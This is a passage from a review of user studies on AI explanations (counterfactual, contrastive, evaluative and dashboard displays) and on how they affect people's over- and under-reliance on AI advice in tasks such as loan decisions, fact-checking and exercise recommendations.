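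People rated the counterfactuals as less understandable than feature-importance scores (p = 0.015). People who saw counterfactuals also found the AI's prediction and accuracy figures less clear than people who saw those figures without an explanation did (p = 0.039).

Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals raised accuracy, although the improvement in their planned analysis missed the strict threshold of 0.01 that they had set because they were testing several hypotheses (p = 0.0149). An unplanned analysis separated right advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 (p = 0.0015), which would raise an accuracy of 20 per cent to about 37 per cent. When the advice was right, accuracy hardly changed because the coefficients almost cancel out (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

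The paper also reports that counterfactuals increased reliance when the AI was right (p = 0.0051), but the coefficient behind this claim measures how much the effect on reliance differed between right and wrong advice. With only two possible decisions, anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly, so reliance and accuracy are two measures of the same choices. Together, the results fit a drop in over-reliance better than a rise in reliance on right advice.

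This is the more useful effect for a bank, but the comparison is weak. Cau and Spano's baseline is the group without AI, and they found no significant differences in accuracy among the groups with AI. The study therefore cannot show that a bank already displaying the advice would gain from adding counterfactuals. It does give a reason to think the counterfactuals' content mattered, because showing similar past applications in almost the same layout had no measurable effect.

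### Earlier trials

Warren, Keane and Byrne studied whether counterfactuals help people predict an AI's output. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would find people over the legal alcohol limit for driving. During training, one group read counterfactuals, for example, that someone would have been under the limit with three drinks instead of five. Another group read causes, for example, that the person was over the limit because of the five drinks. A control group read only the result.

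In a later test without explanations, people who had read counterfactuals made more accurate predictions than the control group, but not more accurate predictions than people who had read causal explanations. The counterfactual group still reported more trust and satisfaction than the causal group. Participants understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, better than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. This matters for loan decisions, where many counterfactuals concern amounts of money.

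#### Subletting prices

Scharowski and colleagues measured trust and reliance in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023). Their 380 participants set a price for subletting each of six flats, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the price. The control group saw the recommendation alone, and the other groups also saw feature importance or a counterfactual. The study measured reliance as the weight of advice, from 0 (recommendation ignored) to 1 (recommendation adopted).

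| Average weight of advice | Advice alone | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a higher price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| AI recommends a lower price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Counterfactuals had no significant effect across all six flats (p = 0.19), but for the subset of recommendations to lower the price, they increased reliance compared with the control group (p = 0.02). Trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46).

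The study cannot show whether the extra reliance was wise, because the "AI" moved each person's first price up or down by a random 10 to 20 per cent and no true price existed. If anything, the result is a warning, because people gave more weight to random advice when it came with a plausible counterfactual.

#### Pretrial risk

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, had 559 people each estimate how likely 30 defendants were to commit another crime before trial. One group had no AI and another saw only its risk score. Two groups also saw three DiCE counterfactuals. These could change any of the six features in one group, but only age, earlier convictions and the severity of the charge in the other. The last two groups saw a longer or shorter list of the features that had raised or lowered the score.

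None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the risk score alone. People who saw only the score closed 56 per cent of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the AI. The figure was 45 per cent with the more varied counterfactuals and 38 per cent with the restricted ones.

When the AI had wrongly rated a defendant as high or low risk, however, people shown the varied counterfactuals made better estimates than people who saw only the score (p < 0.05). No other explanation had a significant effect on these cases. The varied-counterfactuals group was also the only one whose opinion of the AI's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. The study ran many tests, so either finding could be due to chance.

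In their comments, one participant reported usually lowering the risk estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the AI's score would have dropped, which is how designers hope people will use the decision boundary. Another complained that the counterfactuals explained "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". A third started to ignore them because they involved strange crimes, very large numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. Showing only plausible counterfactuals might have kept that participant's attention.

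#### Stroke rehabilitation

Lee and Chew had seven therapists and ten people without medical training assess stroke patients' movements from videos. Participants made a first assessment before seeing the AI's. They all used two displays, one showing feature importance and the other showing the same feature importance plus counterfactuals. Each display came with eight cases, five of which the AI got wrong.

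The 21 per cent improvement that Lee and Chew report with counterfactuals is a net gain of 29 correct responses to advice across 136 decisions. Participants accepted wrong advice 39 fewer times out of 85 but rejected right advice 10 more times out of 51. Counterfactuals lowered over-reliance by about 46 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 20.

Counterfactual displays helped on balance because the AI was wrong so often. If an AI were right in 80 of 100 cases and people responded at the same rates, the displays would lead them to accept wrong advice about 9 fewer times and reject right advice about 16 more times. The displays would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

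Average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without them. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5 per cent of the cases. People also spent longer on each decision with counterfactuals, 75 seconds compared with 57. The extra time or text may have made them more careful, regardless of the text's content, but 17 people are too few to determine whether it did.

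#### Edible mushrooms

de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, found an advantage for feature importance instead. They recruited 215 people and analysed data from 211, who played a game about which mushrooms were safe to eat. Each person played twice, once with an AI that had been 96 per cent accurate in tests and once with one that had been 60 per cent accurate, and learned after every mushroom whether the choice was a good one. The control group saw the advice alone, and the others also saw feature importance or DiCE counterfactuals.

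| Advice followed | Advice alone | Feature importance | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| Poor AI | 84% | 75% | 81% |

People with feature importance followed the good AI more often than the other groups and the poor AI less often. People with counterfactuals did not differ significantly from those who saw the advice alone. The feature importance group also scored highest on a trust questionnaire, averaging 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.60 for counterfactuals and 4.50 for the control group. The difference was about the same for both AIs, so they reported more trust even in the poor AI, although they followed it less.

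### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if one compares only results with the same control condition. Four of the trials compared point counterfactuals with the advice alone, and none found a significant effect on its overall measure of reliance or accuracy:

| Trial | Measure | Point counterfactuals compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues | Delegation | No significant difference |
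| Scharowski and colleagues | Weight of advice | No significant difference overall |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Accuracy of risk estimates | No significant difference |
| de Brito Duarte and colleagues | Share of advice followed | No significant difference |

Most of the more favourable results come from other comparisons. Cau and Spano's baseline had no AI, and Lee and Chew's participants saw feature importance in both conditions. If point counterfactuals had a large general effect on reliance, it would probably have appeared in at least one of the four trials in the table.

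Counterfactuals may help only when the AI's advice is wrong. They seemed to do so in the pretrial, loan and stroke trials. The subletting trial could not have detected this benefit because its task had no right answers, and the house-price trial could not because its measures did not show whether people delegated the right houses. The mushroom trial could have detected it, but people with counterfactuals followed the poor AI only slightly less often than the control group. Resistance to wrong advice is therefore the most promising effect of counterfactuals, though the evidence comes from unplanned analyses and one very small study.

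The task may explain why feature importance did better with mushrooms and worse in stroke rehabilitation. People assessing a patient could compare the AI's claims with a video. Few mushroom players probably knew whether a different cap colour should change the advice, so they had little way to check a counterfactual. But they got feedback after every choice, which could have taught them which features to watch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the effect of AI support depends on the task.

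Expertise probably matters too, but these trials provide little evidence about it because nearly all the participants were members of the public. The only professionals were the seven therapists. Counterfactuals reduced the therapists' acceptance of wrong advice by 11 cases in 35 and the laypeople's by 28 in 50. The therapists had less room to improve because wrong advice had damaged their assessments less to begin with.

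The two studies also showed users different kinds of counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues showed the single nearest counterfactual under tight constraints, while Ibrahim and colleagues showed three that DiCE had generated at random, some of them far-fetched, so a poor result for one kind is weak evidence against the other.

### Counterfactuals of the AI's confidence

An AI can also show how confident it is in its advice, and a counterfactual can explain that figure. Le and colleagues search for a nearby case where the advice stays the same but the confidence crosses a chosen threshold *T*. If *U* is the confidence, they minimise

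*d*(*x*, *x*′) + |*U*(*x*′) − *T*|

on the condition that *x*′ gets the same advice as *x* and that *U*(*x*′) lies on the other side of *T*. They define confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely outputs. In the loan case, if the score of 0.42 is the AI's probability for "approve", the probability for "reject" is 0.58 and the confidence is 0.16. With an income of 2,750 the advice would still be to reject, but the confidence would fall to 0.10. The officer would learn what makes the AI hesitate, even if nothing close by would change its mind.

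Le and colleagues tried two ways to show how an AI's confidence changes when a feature changes. The first was a table of examples. For a person whom the AI expected to earn less than $50,000, the table showed that confidence would fall from 57.8 to 30.1 per cent if the person were a manager instead of a service worker. The second was a graph of confidence across all the values of one feature.

An experiment with 180 people compared two counterfactual displays, examples and graphs, with no explanation. Half the participants worked with predictions of income and half with predictions of which employees would leave a company. In each task, 30 people saw examples, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation. Participants saw three people with the same prediction and chose the one about whom the AI would be most confident. Both displays led to better answers and higher trust scores than no explanation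 (p < 0.005). Examples and graphs did not differ significantly in how well people answered. People trusted the AI more with graphs than with examples in the income task, but not significantly more in the employee task.

The control group saw no confidence figures, so some of the improvement may simply come from giving people figures about what they had to predict.

Some participants who saw examples looked for the closest match and missed the trend. In one example, the AI was most confident that an employee would leave at a daily pay rate of 400, the lowest rate shown. Given a choice of 200, 201 and 247, one participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although the AI's confidence rose as pay fell. Graphs made such trends easier to see, but many people would not extend a line beyond the values shown. When categories such as job level appeared as numbers, people often assumed a steady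 trend that did not exist.

Le and colleagues did not ask participants to make decisions with the AI's advice, so their experiment cannot show whether explaining the AI's confidence changes reliance. They found higher trust but did not compare it with how often the AI was right, so they cannot say whether that trust was appropriate.

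## Contrastive displays

Designers build a contrastive explanation by choosing a foil, which is an alternative to the advised option, and showing the user only the dimensions on which the two differ.

### Choosing the foil

Designers have three main sources for the foil:

| Foil | How the system gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model's second choice | It takes the option with the next-highest score | The user may never have considered that option |
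| The user's own answer | The user decides before seeing the advice | It takes an extra step, and there is no contrast if the user agrees with the AI |
| A predicted human answer | A separate model learns from people's unaided decisions | The prediction may be wrong for this user |

A contrastive display can use the model's second choice as the foil, the alternative it compares with the recommendation. This takes no extra computation, because most models already score every option. Buçinca and colleagues object that people and models may rank the options differently. For their study of exercise recommendations, they compared the model's second choice with a predicted human answer for 1,000 invented people, and the two matched about 63 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a display using the model's second choice would have explained why the recommendation was better than an exercise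 that people were less likely to pick.

The user's own answer is, in principle, the best foil. But collecting it requires users to decide before they see the AI's advice, and this step has had mixed effects on reliance. Using a predicted answer avoids the step, and in fields with established guidelines, designers could use the option the guidelines recommend.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), if the user has not named a foil, the system considers every option it could have taken instead and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them. The explanation is longer than one based on a single guessed foil, but less likely to omit the comparison the user wanted.

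### From two options to an explanation

Buçinca and colleagues divide the work among four modules:

- The task model picks the option to advise.
- The human model predicts what a person would probably choose, and this becomes the foil.
- The contrast module finds the dimensions on which the two options differ.
- The presentation module, a language model, turns those differences into sentences.

In one study, participants choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who exercises little. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates and contrasts it with resistance training, the foil.

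The task model scores each exercise by how well it suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers derived the weight of each dimension from an expert in human movement, who ranked exercises for 12 invented people. The human model works the same way, but its weights come from 100 choices that 20 laypeople made without help. The foil is the exercise that the human model scores highest, excluding the one the AI advises.

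The contrast module then uses the expert's weights to compare the two exercises. If *x* is the person, *y* the advised exercise and *y*′ the foil, it calculates the difference vector

Δ = *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, *y*) − *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, *y*′)

Here *g* lists how well an exercise suits the person on each dimension, *w* lists the weights, and the symbol ∘ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry. With invented numbers, Natalie's case might look like this:

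| Dimension | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Improves flexibility | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Indoors | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| In a group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The display leaves out every dimension with a difference of zero. Positive values are reasons for pilates and negative values are reasons for resistance training. When the advised exercise has the higher total, at least one value must be positive, but none has to be negative.

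The researchers instructed GPT-4 to acknowledge any advantages of the foil first, then explain only the points on which the advised exercise is better. Natalie's display first states that many people would choose resistance training for her. It then says that resistance training may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The one-sided explanation for the same case is longer. It lists the suitable intensity of pilates, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and the indoor group classes. The list includes muscle strength as a reason for pilates, although resistance training builds strength better. A reader who knew little about exercise could not tell from the list which reasons determined the choice of pilates.

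### The exercise experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested these displays on 628 people. Each participant first chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more with one of the displays, and finally for another five without help. The AI was right on ten of the 14 cases, or 71.4 per cent, while unaided people chose the best exercise about 30 per cent of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's advice with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw contrastive explanations straight away, one with a predicted foil and the other with a random one. Participants in the last group answered first, then saw a contrastive explanation with their own answer as the foil, or a one-sided explanation if they had agreed with the AI.

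The study measured learning by the share of right answers in the final five cases, adjusted for performance in the first five.

| Display | Learning | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 54% |
| Contrastive, user's own answer | 0.43 | 59% |

In one study, people learned more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was 0.08, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. People given one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than people given no AI. The study tested learning immediately afterwards, so it does not show how long the gain lasts.

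The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. People learned somewhat more with a predicted foil than with a random one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A random exercise still met some of the person's needs, so it was often a reasonable alternative. The predicted foils could also have been better. In a check on 50 new cases, the human model's top choice matched the expert model's in 60 per cent of them. When the two matched in the experiment, the researchers used the human model's second choice as the foil, but the display still presented it as what "many people" would choose.

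Contrastive explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance. Accuracy during the 14 cases was also similar, at 56 per cent with a predicted foil and 58 per cent with one-sided explanations. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the display. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it.

No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of explanation changes reliance.

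The design also gave contrastive explanations little chance to reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, it advised the exercise that the human model ranked highest, and the predicted foil was the next on that model's list. Both were wrong, so the display could not point anyone to the right answer. People who rejected the AI's choice were also more likely to pick the foil when they could see it, which in these cases meant replacing one wrong answer with another. The over-reliance figures probably also overstate the influence of the advice, because many people would have made the AI's wrong choices anyway.

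For people who decided first, the foil was their own answer, so when they were right and the AI was wrong, the display compared the right answer with the AI's wrong one. But the explanation presented their answer as inferior, and over-reliance in this group was 59 per cent. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at the user's own choice is especially persuasive. This group also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw a predicted foil straight away.

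A better test would include a group that sees only the advice, and cases where the AI is wrong and the foil is right. In those cases, a contrastive explanation would still give reasons to prefer the AI's choice. It could help a user who noticed that the reasons were weak, but it might also lead a user to abandon the right answer.

### Insulin advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. A fictitious system gave advice based on factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature. One group saw contrastive rules with the advice, another saw contrastive examples, and the control group saw the advice without an explanation.

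With a rule, the user might read that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. This is a counterfactual explanation, as the term is used here. The examples were two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had.

The first experiment tested whether explanations helped people understand the system. After 18 practice cases, the 45 participants predicted its advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor than either of the other groups (p < 0.001), but no better at predicting the advice. They also had a stronger sense of understanding the system than the control group had, but people's sense of understanding did not correlate significantly with how well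 they did on either task.

The second experiment tested reliance with another 45 people. The system was right two-thirds of the time. Participants first completed 18 practice cases, learning after each decision whether it was correct. They then made 30 decisions with advice, and two of the groups also received explanations.

People followed the advice more often when it came with rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) than when it came with no explanation. The type of display accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19).

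van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation persuaded people even when the advice was wrong. They did not report how often people followed right and wrong advice separately, but the two results together support them. With only two possible doses, following more right advice adds correct decisions and following more wrong advice removes them. If people follow more advice overall and the number of correct decisions stays the same, the additional advice they follow must be wrong as often as it is right.

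However, the groups had only about 15 members each, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement in decisions. The result for rules is especially fragile because the researchers excluded one person in that group who had followed only a third of the advice, and they acknowledge that this changed the outcome of the analysis.

Rules had no clear benefit, which is still disappointing because the system's mistakes followed a pattern that rules could have revealed. For example, the system advised a higher dose for heat only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Someone who had learned the correct threshold during practice could have used the rule to spot the error.

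### Explanations of software agents

Winikoff tested contrastive explanations of a system's actions rather than its advice. The systems were belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, then rated how much they trusted each one. They made no decisions with either system, so the study provides evidence about trust but not reliance.

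A contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card, the explanation needs only two of those parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

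Of 161 people who responded, Winikoff analysed 104, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. They had seen full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows:

| Explanation | Median trust in the two systems |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 and 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 and 3.17 |
| Contrastive | 3.50 and 3.67 |

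Both medians for full explanations are lower than the medians for the other groups, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.04), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

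The control group's results make it at least as plausible that full explanations lower trust as that contrastive explanations raise it. Without that group, the study would have found that contrastive explanations raise trust. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations put people off. The study also cannot show whether the differences in trust were appropriate, because it did not include a system that people ought to distrust.

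People did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations either. They preferred them in two scenarios, full explanations in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. A poorly chosen foil may explain some of this. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was to toss it in the air. The contrastive explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment would want to know.

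### Arguments for and against each option

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one option over another. Some displays instead give reasons for and against each option, often without revealing which one the AI recommends. Designers hope that users will weigh the reasons themselves and follow wrong advice less often, but users may also reject correct advice more often, or never receive it.

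Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested contrastive explanations in fact-checking. Their 80 participants, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a dataset in which people had tried to write misleading statements. One group saw a verdict from GPT-3.5 with an explanation. Another saw what the paper calls a contrastive explanation, which gave GPT-3.5's argument that the claim was true and its argument that the claim was false, but no verdict.

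The model's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether the model's verdict on the claim was right:

| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Since each claim was either true or false, these figures also measure reliance. People agreed with 65 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts when shown an explanation and 44 per cent when shown arguments for both sides. But with arguments for both sides, they also disagreed with more of the correct verdicts, 27 per cent instead of 13. Both differences were significant.

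At the rates in the table, showing arguments for both sides leads to more right answers only if the model is right less than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 was already more accurate than that. A current model would probably be right more often and could also argue more convincingly for a false claim, which would make showing both sides even less worthwhile.

GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side. Given the claim that a baseball manager ranked third for career wins, it argued that he did, although he ranked fifth. At other times, it failed to argue for the wrong side even when instructed to, which helped people because such a failure is a useful clue that the answer is wrong. In about 27 per cent of the reasons they gave for their decisions, people noted that both arguments had reached the same conclusion.

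In the experiment, people who saw both arguments did not see the AI's verdict, so the fall in over-reliance could have come from showing the opposing argument or from hiding the verdict.

### Dissenting explanations

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) kept the advice visible and added an opposing opinion from another model. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of them saw the main model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group saw only these. A second group also saw the words that supported each prediction, and a third saw the words that supported and opposed it, according to the main model. The dissent group saw the main model's prediction and supporting words, then another model's opposite prediction and its supporting words.

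Over-reliance was lower in the dissent group than among people who saw only the main model's prediction and its supporting words (p < 0.001). It was also lower than among people who saw words supporting both sides, all from the main model (p = 0.009), so extra information does not fully explain the effect. No group saw the opposite prediction without its explanation, so the prediction alone might have worked just as well.

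Reingold and colleagues did not report under-reliance separately. Over-reliance fell and overall accuracy did not drop significantly, which is what one would expect if dissent made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The researchers mistakenly argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely rejected more advice. Suppose dissent lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points. On eight wrong predictions, that would give each person 1.2 more right answers. If the person's total score stayed the same, they must have lost 1.2 right answers on the 12 reviews that the main model judged correctly, which would raise under-reliance by 10 points.

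In this experiment, there were only two possible answers and the researchers chose reviews on which the models disagreed, so the dissenting model was right whenever the main model was wrong. In the exercise study, a wrong recommendation came with a wrong foil. This difference may be one reason why over-reliance fell in this experiment but not in the exercise study.

However, the models disagreed on only 10 per cent of the test reviews, so most advice would come without a dissent. Reingold and colleagues propose ways to train models that disagree more often, and even to produce a dissent for almost any case by retraining a model until its answer changes. Dissents produced that way might make users more sceptical of all advice, but they could not help users identify which advice to doubt, because designers could produce one whether or not the main model was wrong.

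### Evaluative AI

Miller proposed a more general alternative called evaluative AI, which one of the chat groups in He and colleagues' loan study also used. The user considers a possible answer, and the system provides evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach and predicts that users' trust will be better calibrated when the system does not present a single answer as correct. Warren and colleagues group evaluative AI with designs that make people think before they see advice, since both encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves.

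Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures the evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. If *h* is a possible answer and *xᵢ* is one feature of the case, the weight is

woe(*h* | *xᵢ*) = log [ *P*(*xᵢ* | *h*) / *P*(*xᵢ* | not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses are new, but only 20 per cent of other houses are. Expensive houses are three times as likely to be new as other houses, so newness has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If a third of all houses are expensive, the odds that a house is expensive are 1 to 2 before one knows its age. Learning that it is new triples the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent. If the features are independent, the system can add their weights to get the total evidence for each answer.

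In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The evaluative group saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. For the groups without a recommendation, the researchers counted how often people's answers matched the recommendation the model would have given.

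| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Over-reliance fell by about 20 points in both groups that did not see the AI's recommendation. This suggests that hiding it produced most of the fall, and that evidence on the other options added little. That evidence did seem to limit under-reliance, which was much lower when people could compare all three prices. The evaluative group took no longer than the others, and its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better.

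The model was wrong about half the houses, which favoured a display that lowers reliance. Compared with the recommendation, the evaluative display lowered over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6. If those rates held at other levels of model accuracy, and everyone who avoided the model's mistake found the right price, the evaluative display would lead to more right answers than the recommendation as long as the model was right less than about 76 per cent of the time. The true limit is lower because there were three prices, so a person could reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

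Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their decisions in writing. The evaluative group, who saw evidence for every price, mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price when the correct answer was high. The evidence led everyone in the evaluative group to choose medium, even though the recommendation was hidden.

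## Dashboards

Each kind of explanation gives users only part of the information they may need. A loan officer may learn that the advice would have changed if the applicant's income were 400 higher, but still not know which features counted most against the applicant or how the AI treats income in general. A dashboard lets the officer look up all of this on one screen. The main test of whether that helps is the loan study that He and colleagues ran at Delft University of Technology.

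### The five panels

He and colleagues chose their panels with the help of a published bank of questions that people ask about AI advice.

| Panel | Main questions it answers | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Why this advice? | Opens the panel |
| Partial dependence plot | How does this feature affect credit worthiness in general? | Picks a feature |
| Counterfactual explanation | Why not the other decision? What would lead to it? | Opens the panel |
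| What-if editor | What if the applicant were different? | Enters new values |
| Decision path | Why this advice? What would keep it the same? | Opens the panel |

The invented applicant earns 2,600 a month, wants to borrow 15,000 and has a score of 0.42. The feature-importance panel uses SHAP, a method that divides the gap between this score and the average score among the features. In this example, the average applicant earns 3,200 and asks for 13,000, and the average score is 0.58. The score rises by 0.02 for each extra 100 of income and falls by 0.02 for each extra 1,000 of loan, so the low income accounts for −0.12 and the large loan for −0.04. The panel shows these as a long bar and a short one. In a more complicated model, the effect of a low income can depend on the size of the loan. The division then depends on which feature the program changes first, so SHAP averages each feature's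 contribution over all possible orders.

For the partial dependence plot of income, the program gives every applicant in its data the same income *v*, averages the AI's scores, and repeats this for other incomes:

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *z*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of applicants and *z*ᵢ stands for all the other features of applicant *i*. The curve is the same whichever application the officer has open, so if a higher income helps employees but makes no difference for the self-employed, the curve shows a moderate rise that is wrong for both groups.

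The counterfactual panel shows that an income of 3,000 would have led to approval. Officers can test their own suspicions in the what-if editor. For example, an officer who thinks the AI ignores the applicant's repaid loan can delete that loan from the profile and see whether the output changes.

The decision path might run from "income below 2,800" through "loan above 12,000" to "reject". It is easy to read, but the AI in the Delft study was an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many trees. A path through a single tree presumably only approximates how the model reached its advice.

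### Why choice might help, and why it might not

People want to know different things about an AI, and a single explanation that covered everything would be hard to read. He et al. argue that panels which open one at a time can cover a lot together while each stays simple. Users who explore several panels should form a fuller and more coherent picture of the AI, and so judge better when to follow it.

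A dashboard helps only if users know which panel to open. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, point out that users have to translate a clinical question into the right view, which is hard without training in machine learning. Similarly, a loan officer who wonders whether the AI has misjudged a seasonal worker would have to work out which panel is relevant.

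A more serious worry is that the panels persuade without informing, because all five describe the same model. Suppose the AI gives far too much weight to income. The feature-importance panel then has a long bar for income, the plot climbs steeply with income, the counterfactual raises the income, and the decision path starts with income. An officer could easily count these as four separate reasons to reject the applicant, although they all come from the same mistake.

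### The Delft loan study

The 306 participants decided on each of the ten applications before and after seeing the advice. Each time, they also named the three features that mattered most to them and rated their confidence. They earned £4 plus 5 pence for every right decision. The AI made the same three mistakes for everyone, rejecting two good applicants and approving one bad one. In a pilot without AI, 20 people had been right about 60 per cent of the time, so He and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 70 per cent to make its advice useful but risky to accept blindly.

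Besides the control and dashboard groups, three groups got the explanations through a chat:

- In the guided chat, a program with fixed rules offered the same five methods through buttons and menus.
- The evaluative chat added comments on how the user's own three features fared in the AI's explanations, an idea taken from evaluative AI.
- In the agent group, people could type any question. GPT-4 chose which method to run and described the result in its own words.

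He and colleagues regarded the dashboard as the established standard and expected the chats to outperform it. They added the agent group later, in a follow-up that was not preregistered, so random assignment probably covered only the other four groups. Comparisons with the agent are therefore weaker evidence.

| | Control | Dashboard | Guided chat | Evaluative chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
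| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR (switches to right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right answers kept) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

People with explanations, whichever interface they used, agreed with the AI, switched to its answers, and gave up their own right answers significantly more often than the control group. The dashboard group's gains in RAIR and accuracy were not significant. He and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses, and the overall tests for RAIR (p = 0.026) and accuracy (p = 0.059) did not meet it. The guided chat's advantage in RAIR over the control group is therefore also tentative, although the paper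 reports it as significant.

The dashboard may have done some good as well as harm. Judging by the spread of the scores, the 95 per cent interval for its effect on RAIR runs from about zero to a gain of 0.30, and the interval for RSR runs from a loss of 0.12 to a loss of 0.44. The gain in RAIR is less certain than the loss in RSR, but it may be just as large.

Since there were only two options, the agreement fraction and the accuracy together reveal how much right and wrong advice people followed. Out of ten pieces of advice, let *a* be the number of right ones that a person follows and *b* the number of wrong ones. For the control group,

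*a* + *b* = 7.4 and *a* + (3 − *b*) = 6.2

which gives 5.3 for *a* and 2.1 for *b*. The same calculation for the dashboard group gives 6.05 and 2.55. The control group therefore followed about 76 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice, while dashboard users followed 86 and 85 per cent. They hardly distinguished between the two at all. They still got slightly more decisions right, because most of the advice was right. If these rates held for other AIs, the dashboard would start to lower accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

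No group reached the 70 per cent that people would have scored by following the AI every time.

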